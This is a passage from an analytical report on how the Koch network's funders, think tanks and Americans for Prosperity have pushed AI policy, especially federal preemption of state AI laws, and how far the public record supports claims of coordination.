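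But the White House hired Ball, and the Koch network does not control the White House. DeSmog notes that the network and the administration disagree on tariffs. Ball also skipped the mobilisation stage, going straight from a research centre into government, and his later employer had taken nearly $1 million from a funder focused on AI's risks. DeSmog quotes him saying that data centres will probably increase the use of natural gas, which would suit Koch's companies, but a forecast is not evidence that he shaped the plan for their benefit. Nor does his job history show that Mercatus research influenced the plan. Showing that would require matching passages in the plan to papers that Mercatus had already published.

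### What tax returns leave out

Anyone who relies on a database of tax returns can miss the trust's grants. On the form, the trust entered "See attached" in place of the recipients' names and listed them separately. Siviq's *The Seminar Network Inc*, which copies the machine-readable version under the trust's legal name, therefore shows a single recipient called "See Attached" that received $131,967,634 for "Various" purposes. A search there for the Abundance Institute, one of the trust's largest grantees, would find nothing.

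The full list is also incomplete, because the return doesn't include the award letters that the trust sends to each grantee. These letters ban lobbying and political uses of the money and may require a report on how the grantee spent it. If a letter asked for a series of papers on state AI laws, the return could still list the grant as "General Operating". The letters may also ask for nothing beyond lawful use of the money.

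Some grants also go to organisations that pass money on. In 2024 the trust gave $2.7 million to National Philanthropic Trust, which manages charitable accounts for donors, and $2.8 million to Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, which runs projects for other funders. The trust's return does not list the final recipients, so a group not named there could still have received some of the money. About three-quarters of the contributions the trust itself received that year came from two organisations in the network, the Charles Koch Charitable Fund and the Stand Together Foundation. Tracing money from a think tank back to its donors is harder still, because public charities do not have to publish their donors' names.

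The returns also come out late. The trust signed its 2024 return on 17 November 2025, almost eleven months after the year ended, and 2024 is the latest year in ProPublica's *Stand Together Trust*. On that timetable, grants from 2025, when Ball was working on the AI Action Plan, would become public around the end of 2026, and grants from 2026 a year later.

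## Americans for Prosperity's AI campaign and how it is read

AFP has published enough about AI to test for the two remaining signs that the Koch network is following Fink's theory in its approach to AI: borrowed work and coordination between the network's groups.

### From reporting rules to state laws

AFP's campaign began as a fight over presidential power. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that required developers of some AI systems to give the government their safety-test results. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets a president direct industry for national defence. According to Americans for Prosperity's *AI regulation*, the AFP Foundation began a records investigation of the order within weeks. In *Preventing Abuse of the Defense Production Act*, Schmidt and Kimbrell (2024), two of the foundation's staff, told a House subcommittee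 that treating AI as an emergency gave the president economic powers that belong to Congress. They also objected to using the act for baby formula and mineral mining.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule based on Biden's order. According to the law firm Steptoe, it would require developers of advanced models and owners of large computing clusters to report to the department every quarter. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024) called for the rule's withdrawal, arguing that AI was not an emergency and that indefinite reporting would deter innovation and expose companies' confidential information.

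President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office in January 2025, and AFP turned to the states. That March, Americans for Prosperity (2025) answered a White House request for ideas on its AI Action Plan. AFP's analysts Faith Burns and James Czerniawski counted more than 800 AI proposals in the states so far that year, about 11 a day. They asked for a moratorium that would give Congress and federal regulators a "learning period". They also wanted protection for open-source AI, faster energy permits, and "sandboxes", which temporarily relax the rules so firms can test new products.

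In October, Americans for Prosperity (2025) repeated the request for a temporary moratorium in a second submission to the White House. Its analyst Mario Ottero wrote that a moratorium "would not infringe upon state authority". That is hard to accept, since his reason for wanting one was that states were passing too many laws.

The largest joint effort came on 28 January 2026, when Americans for Prosperity (2026) and 42 other organisations urged Congress to adopt temporary federal preemption, a national law that would override certain state AI laws. Alliance for the Future, which signed the letter, wrote in *Why We Signed the Coalition Letter on Federal AI Preemption* that AFP had "spearheaded" the effort. Other signatories included the network's LIBRE Initiative and Concerned Veterans for America, as well as the Abundance Institute and R Street, two think tanks that Stand Together Trust funds.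 Czerniawski also signed, but by then he worked for another group, the Consumer Choice Center.

This letter is the best public evidence that the network's groups coordinate on AI, because an activist group organised it and think tanks with the same funder signed it. But it falls well short of showing that the groups work as a production line. Advocacy groups in Washington often sign joint letters, and technology trade associations such as NetChoice and the Consumer Technology Association, which have their own reasons to want preemption, also signed this one. No known document shows the network paying for an AI study so that AFP could campaign on it.

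On 24 March AFP headed another letter, which urged Congress to adopt the White House's new legislative framework for AI. Independent Women (2026), one of the 32 signatories, published the letter. The framework covered preemption and six other areas, including child protection and workforce development, according to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*. R Street and Concerned Veterans for America, which had signed in January, did not sign this time. AFP's federal filings on AI seem to have stopped earlier. A list of regulatory comments by Americans for Prosperity that runs to late April 2026 has no AI entry after December 2025, when AFP posted a comment on AI exports.

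### What the footnotes cite

*Documents Show Koch Network's 'Structure of Social Change' in Action*, a 2019 DeSmog article by Ben Jervey about energy policy, was an earlier attempt to trace borrowed work in the network. It examined a 2012 AFP Foundation brief opposing state requirements for renewable power. Seven of the brief's ten endnotes led to the Institute for Energy Research, a Koch-funded think tank run by a former Koch Industries lobbyist, and an eighth led to Cato.

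AFP's submissions on AI look very different.

| Document | References | References to Koch-funded groups |
|---|---|---|
| AFP Foundation energy brief, 2012 | 10 | 8 (Institute for Energy Research 7, Cato 1) |
| White House submission, March 2025 | 36 | 2 (Abundance Institute) |
| White House submission, October 2025 | 4 | 0 |
| State AI playbook, January 2026 | 6 | 4 (American Legislative Exchange Council) |
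| Preemption letter, January 2026 | 0 | 0 |

In the two White House submissions, only 2 of 40 footnotes cite a Koch-funded think tank. Most of the others cite government documents or energy figures from companies such as Goldman Sachs and Georgia Power. Schmidt and Kimbrell likewise relied on a former senator, congressional researchers and Utah's attorney general. They do not cite a Mercatus Center paper that also discusses Biden's use of the Defense Production Act for AI.

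The comparison is not quite fair, because Jervey chose the energy brief as an example of the pattern. The readers also differed, since AFP used such briefs to give talking points to its members and friendly politicians, whereas White House officials would expect official data.

When AFP writes about AI for its own supporters, its sources more closely resemble those in the energy brief. In a 2024 newsletter, Czerniawski of Americans for Prosperity quoted Adam Thierer of R Street, linked to a post by Neil Chilson, and recommended a video from "our friends at the Abundance Institute". The only other outside expert he quoted on AI ran the Alliance for the Future, which later signed both letters. Czerniawski also put policy ideas into terms citizens could understand, as Fink expected activists to do, starting with school apps and the Apple Watch.

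In the March 2025 submission, Burns and Czerniawski wrote that open-source software had created more than $8 trillion in value. Their footnote cites a Harvard Business School working paper on the subject and a comment that Chilson and a colleague had filed for the Abundance Institute a year earlier. The figure seems to have followed Fink's full sequence, from a university to a think tank to an activist group. But there is no sign that Koch paid for the Harvard paper. The footnote also links to a file in Czerniawski's downloads folder whose name looks like a federal docket number, so he probably found the comment in a public docket.

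The clearest borrowing is in Americans for Prosperity's *AI Policy Reform Playbook* (2026), a guide for state policymakers. Four of its six references are model bills from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which drafts legislation for states to copy and which Jervey describes as Koch-funded. One is a "right to compute" act, which requires a government to prove a legitimate interest before restricting computing. Montana passed the first such law in April 2025, and the State Policy Network credits the Frontier Institute, a Montana think tank, with the work behind it. AFP was already promoting the idea in March, when Czerniawski (2025) recommended the Montana and New Hampshire proposals to Texas legislators and urged them to reject an AI bill of their own.

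Right-to-compute laws are therefore the best example of AFP campaigning on an AI policy that think tanks had developed. It is unclear whether Koch money paid for the Frontier Institute's work on these laws.

### Doors, calls and petitions

Fink's last stage should end with citizens pressing their representatives. AFP can organise that, though its $20 million campaign in 2025 was for Trump's tax and spending law, the Big Beautiful Bill, not for AI policy. DeSmog reports that in that campaign AFP, by its own count, knocked on nearly 500,000 doors and made more than 475,000 phone calls.

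Versions of that bill would have stopped states from regulating AI for five or ten years, but senators voted 99-1 to remove the provision, according to the Center for American Progress's *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*. AFP had asked the White House for a moratorium that March. But there is no evidence that AFP's canvassers discussed AI with anyone, and the group celebrated the bill's passage as a major victory even though the moratorium was gone.

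In *Cut the bureaucracy, power the AI future*, Americans for Prosperity said it was "rallying citizens across America" and asked them to sign a petition for faster permits for energy projects. The petition did not concern rules on AI itself.

The closest AFP came to local organising on AI rules was an event its New Hampshire chapter held in late 2025. NH Journal reported that the chapter's deputy director moderated a discussion of the right to compute between Keith Ammon, the legislator who sponsored the state bill, and Juliana Heerschap of the Abundance Institute. An activist group, a think tank and a legislator were all promoting the same bill, which is how Fink's last two stages are supposed to work together. But the audience was tech advocates, lawmakers and entrepreneurs, and Ammon's bill had stalled.

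Opponents of preemption have a better record of mobilising citizens. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports AI safeguards, reported more than 25,000 petitions against overriding state AI laws. More than 3,000 came from the districts of three Democrats who lead their party's commission on AI.

AFP might struggle to match that, because many of the conservatives it would need oppose data centres. Plautz (2026) reported in *The right rises against data centers* that grassroots opposition was pushing Republican officials to call for more guardrails. Byron Donalds, a Republican running for governor of Florida, promised in his advertisements to protect families from data centres. If Michael Joyce was right that a donor's projects succeed when they match what citizens already want, AFP had good reason to take its case on AI to officials.

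### What Koch, Inc. stands to gain

In a 2025 investigation, DeSmog attributed AFP's work on AI to the interests of Koch's company, now called Koch, Inc. On this view, looser rules for AI and energy would lead to more data centres and more demand for oil and gas. Neither AFP nor the company responded to DeSmog's request for comment.

Koch, Inc. announced a partnership with the software firm C3 AI in 2020 to improve its operations, and around that time it led a $125 million investment in a cloud-computing start-up. These deals are weak evidence of why AFP opposes state regulation, because large companies of all kinds now use AI.

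The data-centre business is a more direct interest. Koch, Inc. said in October 2025 that its real-estate arm had been moving into building data centres in cities such as Chicago and Atlanta. The next month, Americans for Prosperity (2025) recommended that the Energy Department study ways to supply data centres with power outside the traditional grid. AFP had already devoted several pages to power for data centres in its March submission, and Czerniawski and Burns (2025) raised the subject again with a House working group in May, so the timing is less suspicious than it looks. The company may have been planning its data centres by then, but no known document shows that it influenced what AFP wrote.

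DeSmog's evidence on fossil fuels is the most convincing. AFP's petition cites surging data-centre growth as a reason to speed up permits, but it also calls for more exports of crude oil and liquefied natural gas, which would not power American data centres. In the petition, AFP seems to be using AI as a new argument for an energy programme it would want anyway, and from which Koch's refining, pipeline and gas businesses could profit. But AFP also supports nuclear power. Burns and Czerniawski complained that regulation holds back nuclear reactors, and the New Hampshire event featured the head of a company developing small ones.

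Koch's business interests also don't explain several of AFP's positions on AI. In Texas, Czerniawski objected partly because the bill would have restricted how social-media companies use AI to moderate content, which he thought violated their free-speech rights. In October 2025 Ottero criticised a proposal to make American chipmakers serve domestic customers before foreign ones. A free-trader would oppose that proposal, but a company that builds data centres in Chicago might well like it. Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Endorses Bipartisan Efforts to Maintain America's Leadership in Tech* (2020) backed two federal AI bills, but those bills were mainly about the government's own expertise and use of AI, so supporting them is weak evidence of why AFP opposes regulation.

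Either Koch's libertarian beliefs or his company's profits could explain most of AFP's requests, and the public record doesn't show how much each one matters. His beliefs explain more of the AI positions than the profits do, but the profits explain the position on gas exports better than any concern about AI does.

### The case for a pause and the case against it

Supporters of preemption point out that AI products cross state lines, so a company that sells one product nationwide may have to satisfy every state's rules. In the January letter, AFP and its allies argued that large firms can absorb the cost of complying but start-ups can't, and that a few states could set policy for the whole country. They asked for a limited pause in which existing laws would still apply while Congress wrote a national framework. Some Democrats have shared parts of this concern. Burns and Czerniawski noted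 that Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, had warned of "a complex compliance regime" even as he signed his state's AI law.

There is reason to doubt the promise that the pause would be temporary. The January letter gives no length for it and does not identify the state laws that Congress should override. Burns and Czerniawski cited the 1998 Internet Tax Freedom Act as their precedent for a moratorium, and they praised Congress for making that act permanent in 2016. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the act is a poor precedent because it dealt with one clearly defined activity, taxation.

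Counting bills also exaggerates the conflict between state laws, since many bills never pass. An August commentary in Fortune (2026) argued that the fear of a patchwork "bears little resemblance to reality", because the states that have acted are increasingly creating a national standard in practice. This argument answers the complaint about cost better than the complaint about democracy. AFP's allies object to a few states making national policy even when their rules are consistent, presumably because people elsewhere did not elect those legislators.

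Opponents mainly object that states would lose their protections and get nothing in return. The Center for American Progress accepts that federal law should sometimes override state law, but says that the 2025 moratorium set no minimum standards. The Senate version did not exempt criminal laws, so it might have blocked a Utah law against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. AFP later took a milder position, recognising in the March letter that states have an important role in enforcing laws that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud.

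The opposition also extends beyond AFP's usual opponents on the left. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* quotes the Teamsters union, the National Conference of State Legislatures and the Institute for Family Studies, a research group that studies marriage and children. It also quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who called a ten-year moratorium "far too blunt an instrument". Some Republicans object on constitutional principle. The Next Web (2026) described one who thought it especially important to defend states' rights while his own party held the White House.

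AFP and its allies have had more success with the White House than with Congress. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-June 2026 Congress had stalled while states continued to legislate. That month Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft law with national rules for AI. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) described it as the latest attempt at preemption and said that any such law would need bipartisan compromise. Opponents objected immediately and, in a joint letter published by Check My Ads, urged Congress to "set a strong federal floor, and let the states build on it".

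### The AI industry's own money

Any success on AI policy will be hard to credit to AFP, because AI companies want much the same thing and have spent heavily on politics. AI developers, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). The money went to super PACs, which can spend without limit on elections, and to groups that do not disclose their donors. AFP spent more than $157 million in the 2024 elections, but it campaigns on many issues and has not published how much it spends on AI.

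The industry does not all want the same policy. *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (Bond and McDaniel, 2026) describes spending on competing visions of AI's future, so the $180 million can't all count as support for preemption. In July 2026 one group, Public First Action, announced a $15 million project to win Republicans over to AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*).

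Even so, the part of the industry that agrees with AFP has plenty of money. Build American AI, whose director signed both of AFP's letters, says it has $50 million for campaigns in favour of data centres, nearly nine times what Stand Together Trust gave the Abundance Institute in 2024. Moore (2026) reports in *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers* that its backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president. Cawley (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Blackstone, Softbank form US data center lobbying group* that in October 2026 OpenAI, the investment firm Blackstone and the technology investor SoftBank formed a lobbying group whose first task is to stop states from blocking data centres.

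The Center for American Progress found that large AI companies and their trade associations had asked for preemption in 2025, in response to the same White House request that Burns and Czerniawski answered. The companies did not need AFP to suggest it.
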